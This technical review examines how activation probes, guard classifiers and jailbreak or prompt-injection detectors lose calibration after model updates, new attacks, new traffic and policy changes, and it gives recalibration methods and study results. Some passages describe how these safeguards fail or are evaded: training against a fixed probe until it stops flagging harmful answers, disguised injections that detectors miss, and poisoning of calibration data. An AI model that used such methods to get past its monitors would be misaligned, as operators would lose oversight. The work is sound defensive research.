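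In two studies of OLMo models, probe results changed most during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probe directions at four stages of training. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reasoning training were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. The base model's direction had a similarity to the later ones of only 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), probe accuracy on OLMo-2-7B rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off.

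Shire and Kim describe two relevant studies, though neither tested a frozen harm probe. In a concurrent study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, old probes were kept as the models went through supervised, preference and reinforcement learning. The old probes did worse than new ones, and most of the gap appeared after the supervised stage. The ranking results are more encouraging in an anonymous October 2026 submission on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. According to Shire and Kim, it reports that probes still rank prompts correctly on other checkpoints, although their thresholds drift.

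Tsatsos also found that probes still work after the model is updated. He trained harm probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them to the developers' chat models and to DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from other sources. In Shire and Kim's main tests of 16 public updates, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. None of their probes would count as stale under Duan's criteria, though some had many more false positives.

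One possible reason for the disagreement with Duan is the choice of layer. Duan counts all six layers equally, including some that a developer would probably not use, while Tsatsos and Shire and Kim select the layers at which their probes work well. Duan's 43% is therefore not the probability that a well-chosen probe will go stale.

The token position may matter too. Duan's probes use the last token before the answer, whereas Tsatsos averages the last eight tokens of the plain prompt, without a chat template. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when they read the text itself, but worked less well at the position where the model forms its answer. A probe may last longer if it reads the user's words instead of the final template token, but someone would have to test this on harmful prompts.

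The training also differed, since each of Duan's add-ons learned from a single dataset, while public chat models have much broader training. None of these studies varies the layer, token position and training separately, so they can't show which matters most. Most are preprints, and all tested only open models, not the commercial versions of Gemini or Claude that use probes.

Even a probe that still works after the update may be worth replacing. In all eight of Tsatsos's comparisons, a new probe trained on the successor had a higher AUROC than the old probe had on the base model, by 0.003 to 0.052. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) likewise found that, with the same number of labels, truthfulness probes made fewer errors on post-trained OLMo-3 models than on the base model.

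A frozen probe is unlikely to keep working if developers use it as a training signal. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model against a fixed probe. The scores of harmful and benign answers both fell until the probe no longer flagged any harmful ones, even though the two groups remained separable. Probes that the researchers kept retraining during fine-tuning rotated by up to about 90° as they tracked the activations.

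### Do guard classifiers avoid the problem?

A guard classifier takes text as input rather than activations, so updating the protected model can't change how it classifies users' prompts. If the classifier also checks the model's answers, the update may change the text it receives, even though its own weights stay the same.

Safety can differ greatly between checkpoints. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints gave unsafe answers to difficult prompts. On SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful requests, the rate was 39.0% for the base model, 3.9% for the final chat model and 7.6% for the final reasoning model. The chat model's rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose after preference training.

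Suppose a guard flags 80% of unsafe answers and 1% of safe ones. If 39.0% of answers are unsafe, about 98% of its flags are correct. If only 3.9% are unsafe, about 76% of its flags are correct, even though it still flags unsafe and safe answers at the same rates. An operator who watched only the share of correct flags would think the guard had got worse.

The guard's actual accuracy could also change, for example if a new model writes longer answers or discusses a dangerous request at length before refusing it. The OLMo study measured the models' answers, not a guard's errors on them, so it doesn't show how common this is. An operator can check for this before release by having the new model answer a stored set of prompts, asking people to label the answers, and comparing the guard's error rates on them with its error rates on the old model's answers.

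## Why can a threshold fail while the probe still ranks prompts correctly?

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a threshold is a fixed number on their scale. An update can therefore push many benign prompts over the threshold without changing how the prompts rank.

Suppose a probe's scores for benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer sets the threshold T at 2.33, which about 1% of benign prompts reach. Scores for harmful prompts are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation and a mean of 3, so the AUROC is 0.983. Then an update raises every score by 1. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.983. But the benign mean is now 1, only 1.33 below T, so about 9.2% of benign prompts reach the threshold.

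A wider spread has a similar effect. If the update multiplies every score by 1.5, the benign mean stays at 0, but T is now only 2.33/1.5 = 1.55 standard deviations above it. The probe then flags 6.0% of benign prompts.

| Change to every score | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0% | 74.9% | 0.983 |
| Add 1 | 9.2% | 95.3% | 0.983 |
| Subtract 1 | 0.04% | 37.1% | 0.983 |
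| Multiply by 1.5 | 6.0% | 92.6% | 0.983 |
| Multiply by 1.5, then add 1 | 18.8% | 98.3% | 0.983 |

The same shift in scores causes a larger error, relative to the target, when the target is stricter. With a 5% target, T would be about 1.64, and adding 1 to every score would flag 26% of benign prompts. That is about five times the target, compared with nine times for the 1% target.

A new threshold fixes all of these cases, but not every kind of damage. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compares two kinds of damage using constructed scores. A large shift left AUROC unchanged but reduced accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%, and choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the loss. Weakening the signal relative to the noise changed AUROC by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy. To tell the two apart, Varshney recommends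 regressing the new scores on the old ones for the same prompts. A pure shift changes the intercept and leaves the slope at 1.

### Sixteen public updates

Constructed scores show that a threshold can fail this way, but not how often it does. Shire and Kim therefore froze probes and thresholds, replaced the models with updated versions, and remeasured the operating point on the same prompts. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets. This gave 18 cells, each of which is one update on one dataset, at the layer chosen for the probe.

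For each cell, they divided the false-positive rate after the update by the rate before it. They say a threshold "fails closed" if the rate at least doubles and "fails open" if it falls by at least half. Each ratio is an average over five probes and 1,000 splits of the benign prompts.

Shire and Kim registered some predictions before they had the results by committing them to their own repository. This is weaker than using a public registry, because readers have to ask for the log that shows when the predictions were committed. Other results, including the failure counts, are descriptive, meaning that no prediction made beforehand covers them. Shire and Kim chose the cut-offs of 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first scores.

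The largest rise in the false-positive rate came with the switch from the base version of Mistral-7B v0.1 to the instruct version, which its developer had trained to follow instructions. On Aegis 2.0, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.006.

The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect. The share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUROC fell by 0.004. False positives fell by more than 90%, so an operator who tracked only false-alarm complaints would think the safeguard had improved.

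| Update | False-positive ratio, 1% target | False-positive ratio, 5% target | Harmful prompts caught at 1% target | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 5.2 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 3.0 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 1.8 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
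| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 1.2 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 3.7 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.109 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, preference training to final model | 1.1 | 1.0 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

The first four rows use Aegis 2.0 and the others use WildGuardMix. The ratio of 17.4 is higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01 because Shire and Kim calculated a ratio for each split and then averaged the ratios.

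The study had two phases, each with nine cells. The Phase 1 cells came from seven updates, six from base to instruct models and one between two base models. The threshold failed closed in eight of these cells. The Phase 2 cells covered four new releases of instruct models and five post-training steps. The threshold failed closed in two of these cells, failed open in one and stayed within the cut-offs in six.

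We can't conclude from these counts that base-to-instruct updates are more likely to make a threshold fail, because the phases also differ in other ways. In Phase 1, both models got the prompt without a chat template, and the probe used the average activation over all tokens. In Phase 2, the instruct models got their chat templates, and the probe used only the tokens of the user's message. Most of the Phase 1 cells used Aegis 2.0, while Phase 2 used only WildGuardMix. Shire and Kim chose the Phase 2 updates by a rule they had registered, but the Phase 1 list follows no written rule.

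The direction of a threshold failure can depend on how a developer builds the probe. When Shire and Kim repeated Phase 2 with a probe on the last token of the chat template, three thresholds failed open and none failed closed. The token position alone may matter a lot, but this test doesn't isolate its effect because they also chose the layer and training settings again. Some separate evidence suggests that the kind of update matters too. Shire and Kim report that in the anonymous study of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, thresholds changed less when a model had already been through post-training.

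The one failure in the open direction also has more than one possible cause. Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 has new weights and a different setting for encoding token positions, and it no longer limits how far back its attention can reach. The study doesn't separate the effects of these changes, and a single case can't show how common such failures are.

The Phase 1 result looks less dramatic under a stricter test. With a 1% target, the threshold T depends on only a few high-scoring prompts, so it can miss the target even if nobody updates the model. Shire and Kim therefore checked whether T missed by more after the update than before. It clearly did for only two of the seven updates tested on Aegis 2.0, the Mistral and Gemma updates in the table. With a 5% target, it did for six of the seven, even though fewer thresholds failed at 5% than at 1% by the first measure. Shire and Kim don't know why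 the two measures disagree.

Hardware differences and the probe's linearity are less likely explanations. Running the same Mistral weights on a different type of graphics processor changed the false-positive rate by less than 1%. When a small neural network replaced the linear probe, seven of the nine Phase 1 cells still had a ratio of at least 2, consistent with a registered prediction of six or more.

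### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

An average false-positive rate can hide a larger change for particular users. Shire and Kim also ran the probes on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts rose by 17%, but the probe flagged the XSTest prompts 2.2 times as often. For the base-to-instruct update of Mistral-7B v0.1, a probe on layer 16 flagged 5.3% of the XSTest prompts before the update and 48.0% after it. These results are also descriptive.

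The content of the fine-tuning data also affects how far the false-positive rate moves from its target. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 with LoRA on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target with general instructions and 21 times the target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They had registered the prediction that PKU-SafeRLHF would do more damage than general instructions at 25, 100 and 400 steps, and the results matched it. They had also registered the prediction that more training would do more damage, but the error was largest after 25 steps.

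The results suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. Each kind of training was run only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that an update meant to make the model safer won't affect its safeguards.

### Estimating the new false-positive rate

In most cells, the change in the mean and spread of the benign scores accounts for the change in false positives. Shire and Kim shifted and rescaled the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then counted how many reached T. They registered this test for 63 Phase 2 cells, which included other layers. In 90.5% of those cells, the predicted change in false positives, expressed as a ratio, was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. When they shifted the scores without rescaling them, this fell to 73.0%.

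Many of those cells were easy to estimate because they had barely changed. Among the 22 that did change, the full method estimated the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 77.3%, compared with 40.9% for the shift alone. The method also uses the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates, so it explains a change after it happens rather than forecasting it.

To get a check that an operator could use after an update, Shire and Kim applied the same idea to the stored calibration prompts. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of these prompts' scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same figures afterwards. The estimated change in the false-positive rate is

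G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so each bracket is the share of a bell curve above T. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. The formula doesn't use harmful prompts or require any new labels.

Suppose T = 2.33 and the benign scores are normally distributed, with their mean rising from 0 to 0.5 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.525 standard deviations above the mean. About 6.4% of benign scores exceed it, compared with 1.0% before, so G is about 6.4 and the check raises an alarm.

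Shire and Kim compared this estimated-rate check with others on the Phase 1 updates, at every second layer of each model. In about 103 of the 156 combinations of cell and layer, the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, or is below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
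| Count the stored benign prompts that reach T | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the stored prompts' scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule uses Duan's criteria, which were meant to find probes that no longer rank prompts well, but these probes still ranked them well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test tests for any difference between two distributions, so it raises an alarm even when scores change only far below T, which has no effect on what the probe flags. Shire and Kim preregistered the prediction that this test would clear fewer of the undamaged combinations. The percentages for the estimated-rate check are descriptive.

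The formula did about as well as counting. It uses all the stored scores, while a count depends on the few near T, so the formula should have an advantage when prompts are scarce. With 200 stored prompts, it ranked the combinations better than counting did, which confirmed a registered prediction. However, the formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and real scores may include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. An operator with thousands of benign prompts could count instead.

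Neither method is reliable for every model. For the base-to-instruct update of Qwen2.5-7B, about three of the 15 layers were damaged in an average split, and the estimated-rate check found only one. The check also cannot measure missed attacks. The operator needs labelled harmful prompts to measure the true-positive rate at T.

### Re-setting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can keep the probe and choose a new T:

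1. Run the stored benign prompts through the updated model.
2. Score them with the old probe, including its stored means and standard deviations.
3. Choose T from the new scores by the same 1% rule as before.

In the example where every score rises by 1, raising the threshold to 3.33 returns the false-positive rate to 1% and the true-positive rate to 74.9%.

In Phase 1, Shire and Kim found that this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. With fresh benign prompts from the same datasets, the range was 0.96 to 1.02. Both results are descriptive.

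Replacing the threshold may lower detection more than the operator would like. After the Mistral-7B v0.1 update, the old threshold caught 79.1% of harmful prompts in Aegis 2.0, but only because it flagged so many prompts of every kind. The new threshold caught 35.1%, slightly less than the 39.6% caught before the update. An operator who needs to catch more has to accept more false positives or train a better probe.

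The operator must have kept the prompts, because the old scores aren't enough, and must be able to read the updated model's activations. The prompts must also resemble those the developer used to set the original threshold. According to Shire and Kim, the anonymous study of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B found that a new threshold missed its target when the benign prompts came from a different population. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering because they determine the new threshold.

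Security companies faced the same problem with malware detectors. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives*, a 2020 paper, describes how a customer can correct a deployed detector that wrongly blocks a file. The correction changes the detector's false-positive rate, so the customer sends the corrected model back to the company, which calculates a new threshold. This lets the customer keep the file private and saves the company from sending out gigabytes of training data. The same arrangement could suit an operator who received a finished probe without the prompts used to set its threshold.

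### How many benign prompts are enough?

The figures of 0.98 to 1.02 are averages over many splits, and an operator who sets one threshold from 1,000 prompts will usually miss by more. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for planning the sample size,

n ≈ 4/(r²p),

where p is the target false-positive rate and r is the relative error that the operator is willing to accept with about 95% confidence.

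| Target false-positive rate | Within 50% of target | Within 25% | Within 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 160 | 640 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |

With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the rule gives a relative error of about 63%, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. A 0.1% target, like the one Cunningham and colleagues used for Claude, needs ten times as many prompts for the same relative precision.

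Berlin, of Cisco AI Defense, proposes recalibrating the whole range of scores at each release, not just one threshold. A stored conversion turns each raw score into one with a fixed meaning. A converted score of 0.3 always stands for a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.5 for 0.1%. The developer fits a new conversion for each model, while the operator's settings for blocking or logging can stay as they are.

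Berlin tested the method on credit-card fraud, with about 60,000 harmless transactions for calibration. On other transactions, a target rate of 1% gave an actual rate of 1.02%, and a target of 0.1% gave 0.1005%. The test used one detector and one split of the data, so it shows that the conversion can be precise but doesn't show whether it stays precise over a series of model releases.

### Using live traffic instead

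An operator without stored benign prompts might use live traffic instead, since most of it is benign. One method is to reset the threshold so that the probe flags the same share of traffic after the update as before. In Shire and Kim's tests, the resulting false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times the target when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update.

But if the harmful share rose to 5% at the time of the update, the method chose too high a threshold, which would have weakened the safeguard just as misuse increased. On the Aegis 2.0 cells, the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

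Another method keeps T and recalculates the means and standard deviations that the probe uses to standardise activations. This worked fairly well on the probe's original training prompts, giving 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. On traffic that was 99% benign, it gave 5 to 24 times the target. The original means came from equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, so they lay between the two groups. Means from live traffic lie close to the benign group, so subtracting them raises benign scores towards the threshold.

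### Why realignment can miss the target rate

Duan tested whether realignment, which maps the new activations back to the old ones, restored AUROC. Shire and Kim checked whether it also restored the false-positive rate at the old threshold.

They tried two kinds of map on the nine Phase 1 cells, the nine Phase 2 cells and nine models they had fine-tuned themselves. Ridge regression finds a linear map that predicts the old activations from the new ones, with a penalty on large coefficients. The Procrustes method allows only a shift and a rotation or reflection. With either map, no probe was stale by Duan's AUROC criteria, but none of the frozen probes had been stale by those criteria before the repair either.

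The false-positive rates were much worse. With ridge regression, the rate was more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 cases. With Procrustes, it was that far off in six of the nine Phase 1 cells, four of the nine Phase 2 cells and three of the nine fine-tuned models. Shire and Kim had registered the prediction that at least six of nine would miss by that much in every group. This held for ridge regression and for Procrustes in Phase 1, but Procrustes missed less often than predicted in the other two groups.

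A map can restore the order of the scores but get their spread wrong. If mapping reduces the standard deviation of the benign scores from 1 to 0.8, only 0.18% of them reach the threshold T = 2.33, instead of 1%. Regression often produces predictions with too little spread, but registered tests gave mixed results on whether this explained the misses. Whatever the cause, a developer who realigns a probe still has to measure its false-positive rate and may need a new threshold.

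### Missed targets without an update

A threshold can also miss its target when the model hasn't changed. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds on one group of examples and measured error rates on another, using the same model for both. The targets were false-positive rates of at most 5% and 10%, much looser than those in the studies of chat safeguards.

For each target, Gao cautiously chose the lowest threshold that would keep the false-positive rate within the limit with 95% confidence, provided that the test examples come from the same population. With 100 benign examples and a limit of 10%, the threshold T is the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth-highest.

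| What the probe predicts | AUROC | False positives, 5% limit | False positives, 10% limit | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a prompt describes a high-stakes situation | 0.945 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 0.934 | 1.8% | 8.7% | 71.9% | 77.8% |
| Whether an agent will follow instructions hidden in a tool's output | 0.803 | 0% | 18.7% | 5.3% | 52.6% |
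| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

The third row comes from AgentDojo, a public test for agents that use tools. The probe flagged 14 of 75 benign cases (18.7%), against a limit of 10%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more would have been about 0.2%. Gao therefore attributes the excess to a difference between the two sets, which involved different user tasks. Combining the probe's scores with those of text-based classifiers gave a false-positive rate of 20.0%.

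An operator who saw a rate of 18.7% after an update might blame the update. Shire and Kim avoid this mistake by measuring the same test prompts before and after the update. An operator can make the same comparison by keeping the old model's results.

The AgentDojo result also depends on what counts as one false alarm. The agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao counted a false alarm if the probe flagged at least one safe attempt. If a probe independently flags 5% of safe attempts, it flags at least one of ten safe attempts with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%. A threshold set on single attempts would give far too many false alarms for an operator who reviews whole tasks.

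The web-agent test has no threshold because it had only 23 independent benign examples for calibration. Gao's rule needs at least

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

benign examples for a limit of α, which is 29 for 10% and 59 for 5%. By the same formula, a 1% limit needs 299. These are bare minimums, at which T is simply the highest benign score and the probe may catch very little.

Gao fixed the methods for AgentDojo and the web-agent test before collecting the test results, but had already seen earlier results for the other two tests. The AgentDojo test had 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe, fewer than the 40 Gao required in advance, so the paper labels the support for this test insufficient. All four rates come from small models or public datasets, and they don't show how often deployed thresholds miss their targets.

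In an exploratory experiment on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe to do well at false-positive rates up to 10% instead of over the whole range. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for the 10% limit, it caught 81.1% of refusals, up from 77.8%, and its false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt for the 5% limit cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. A developer choosing between two probes should therefore compare them at the false-positive rate the operator plans to use, since the one with the higher AUROC may catch less there.

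## What goes out of date when attacks, traffic or policies change?

Safeguards can go out of date even if the operator never updates the model. Attackers find new ways to word a request, new customers and tools send text that nobody tested, and companies rewrite the rules behind the labels. Depending on the change, the developer may need new attack examples, new calibration prompts or new labels.

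### New attacks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how a fixed detector's performance declines over time. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated between February and December 2023. The jailbreaks are reusable wrappers that work with many harmful requests. Most come from a website where users voted on them, and the researchers drew ten for each day. On average, half the draws favoured jailbreaks with many votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users.

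The detector was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The researchers then tried retraining the detector every week. In one version, people labelled every new prompt, which would cost too much in practice. In the other, called self-training, they used the current detector to label the week's prompts and trained the next one on those labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

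| Detector and initial labelled data | Never retrained | Weekly, human labels | Weekly, own labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-billion-parameter model, one month | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Same model, one week | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| Model a third of the size, one month | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Small classifier on a frozen model, one month | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

Self-training matched human labels only when the first detector was already very good. In the second and fourth rows it did slightly worse than no retraining, but the researchers ran those settings only once, so the small losses could be chance. Human labels made a clear difference in the fourth row, which is the closest to an activation probe. Retraining the first detector mattered more at a stricter 0.1% false-positive rate, where the detector caught 99.7% with either kind of label, compared with 95.8% without retraining.

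These results apply best when attacks change slowly. The 3,000 prompts from the voting website reuse 76 wrappers, and the study assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector. The self-trained detector caught only 9% and 12% of prompts from two automated attack methods that were absent from the data.

For unfamiliar attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second check of what a prompt does. If the model gives a harmful answer, the check separates the wrapper from the request, combines the wrapper with ten other harmful requests, and sends them to a small model. It flags the wrapper if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm. The check caught 40% and 59% of the unfamiliar attacks. Because it runs only after the model gives a harmful answer, it is better suited to finding new training examples than to blocking the first attack.

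### Learning from one example

An earlier study, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), tested how much a developer can do with a single example of an attack, assuming the developer notices the successful jailbreak after the fact. For each of six attack strategies, the researchers had a language model write about 1,000 variants. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these variants and benign prompts, and chose the threshold to keep the original refusal rate. Attacks using the same strategies then succeeded 99.6% less often on average, and altered versions of them 93.6% less often. Generating more variants helped much more than using a stronger model to write them.

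Noticing the attack is the hard part, because the attacks that succeed can be the ones that look least harmful. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests into jailbreak wrappers and sent them to Llama 3.1 8B, which gave harmful answers to 27. A classifier that uses the model's attention weights flagged 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones, at a false-positive rate of about 5%. Automated judges decided which attacks succeeded, but the classifier also scored successful attacks lower when a second judge decided. A developer who measures only the share of harmful prompts caught would therefore overestimate the protection.

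Some newer guards store cases to consult at runtime instead of being retrained. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Membrane*, note that guards with a memory of past attacks tend to refuse harmless requests that resemble them. Their guard therefore stores each attack strategy with the conditions for allowing a similar harmless request. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a 93.1% detection rate on prompts from more than ten attack families for a guard that builds its own knowledge base from feedback. In both designs, the memory keeps changing after the tests, so the operator has to save dated copies.

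There is also evidence that attackers can corrupt a guard that learns from traffic. Shire and Kim cite a 2026 paper, *Rapid Poison*, that demonstrated poisoning attacks on the Rapid Response method. Shire and Kim also found that when 10 prompts (1%) in a 1,000-prompt benign set were high-scoring harmful ones, the threshold chosen from that set caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. So few prompts can have this effect because only the top few scores set the threshold.

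### New kinds of input

Companies often set thresholds on short chat prompts and then connect the model to email, documents or other tools. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tests how this change affects detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model processes. The paper sets each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary benign prompts, then keeps it fixed. Three of the four detectors are released classifiers, and the fourth is a general chat model asked for a verdict.

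| Detector | Benign emails and tables flagged | Benign prompts with suspicious words flagged | Hidden instructions missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 39.7% | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86 million parameters | 14.5% | 19.2% | 69.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22 million parameters | 2.7% | 13.0% | 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.1% | 2.9% | 80.5% |

The second column of figures suggests that a safeguard may flag more harmless prompts when a new customer group arrives. If a security company signs up, its staff may regularly write about injection attacks, and ProtectAI-v2 could flag almost half of their harmless prompts.

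The last column covers instructions that change the model's task without containing anything harmful. The detectors missed them for different reasons. Qwen still ranked attacks above benign documents, with an AUROC of 0.909, but nearly all its scores fell below the old threshold, so a new threshold would help. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.424, worse than chance, so no threshold can fix it. Placing the instruction inside a harmless-looking document lowered ProtectAI-v2's average score from 0.523 to 0.070.

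The three released detectors already missed 53% to 84% of direct injections at the 1% setting. Biswas had only 399 benign prompts for choosing the threshold, so the rates are approximate, but the rise from 1% to 40% is far too large for the small sample to explain.

Adding a language can cause the same two problems. The classifier that Luo and colleagues trained on English prompts had an AUROC of 0.985 in English, 0.802 on Chinese translations and 0.778 on French ones. The AUROC was 0.987 on prompts translated out of English and back, so translation errors alone probably don't explain the drop. Resetting the threshold with labelled examples raised the F1 score from 0.688 to 0.749 in French but lowered it slightly in Chinese, from 0.731 to 0.719, so the Chinese prompts needed a better classifier. Simple linear classifiers did even worse on the changed inputs, with average AUROCs of 0.55 and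 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the researchers' main classifier.

Berlin bases his calibration method on the view that attacks change quickly while benign traffic stays comparatively stable. That may be true of an established product, but it stops being true when the operator adds a language, a customer group or a tool, or accepts much longer prompts, as in Google DeepMind's long-context tests. The operator should collect benign examples of the new input before launch and measure the false-positive rate on them separately.

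### How many alarms are correct?

Traffic can also change in its mix alone, with the same effect as in the earlier example of a guard checking a safer model's answers. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The table keeps the rates from that example, 80% and 1%, but makes harmful requests much rarer.

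| Harmful share of traffic | Correct alarms per million requests | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

If a large new customer with harmless users joins and the harmful share of traffic drops from 1% to 0.1%, the share of alarms that are false rises from 55% to over 92%. If the operator responds by raising the threshold, more attacks will get through.

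The opposite mistake, overlooking an attack, is more dangerous. If harmful requests increase tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1% of traffic, total alarms rise only from 10,079 to 10,790 per million requests, so an operator watching the number of alarms could easily miss the change.

In principle, the operator can work backwards from q, the share of all traffic that the safeguard flags:

π = (q − f) / (t − f).

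With q = 1.079%, this gives the correct value, π = 0.1%. But when attacks are rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can greatly distort the estimate. If the true rate were 1.1% and the operator still used 1%, the safeguard would flag about 1.179% of traffic and the formula would give 0.23%, more than twice the real share. Having people label a random sample of alarms is safer, and it also shows what kinds of requests cause them.

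### New rules

A label reflects the rules in force when someone assigned it. Piet and colleagues assume that a prompt's correct label never changes, which is reasonable for jailbreaks but fails when a company changes its policy. Self-training can't adapt a detector to such a change, because the old detector would label new prompts by the old rules.

Meta changed the hazard categories in Llama Guard between versions. The first version had six. Llama Guard 2 had eleven, based on a list from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Llama Guard 3 has fourteen, including new ones for defamation, elections and misuse of code interpreters. Some codes also changed meaning. S5 stands for specialised advice in Llama Guard 2 and for defamation in Llama Guard 3, so an operator who kept an old rule for S5 after upgrading to Llama Guard 3 would act on the wrong category.

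Scores measured under two versions of a policy are not directly comparable. Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts that were all acceptable under the old rules, and 50 of them break a new rule on elections. The new guard flags 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 950. Its false-positive rate is 5% with the old labels but about 1.1% with the new ones, under which it also catches 80% of the newly forbidden prompts.

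A developer who changes the policy has to relabel the affected training examples and test prompts, and check the benign prompts used to set the threshold. If newly forbidden prompts stay in that benign set and score highly, they push the threshold up, just as deliberate poisoning would. To compare the old and new guards fairly, the developer can score both on the categories they share and report results for the new categories separately. A guard that takes its policy as input at runtime may not need retraining, but its test labels still have to match the new policy.

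Monitoring traffic won't reveal a policy change, because the text can look the same as before. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guard whose developers added a category for misinformation about territorial sovereignty. The guard's score on that category was 21.56 before the addition and 98.98 two versions later. AdaptiveGuard, an alternative that learns from inputs it flags as unusual, scored only 18.80. It didn't flag messages in the new category, so it never learned from them.

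### How often should developers retrain?

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares language model safeguards to malware protection. No known method stops every new attack, so the paper proposes collecting threat intelligence and sending out updates without interrupting the service, an approach that favours frequent releases.

The evidence for retraining weekly is weaker than that comparison suggests. In the last month of Piet and colleagues' data, detectors retrained weekly and monthly both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false-positive rate, while one that was never retrained caught 94.5%. Weekly retraining was better than monthly only when the initial data covered a single week and the detector labelled its own data.

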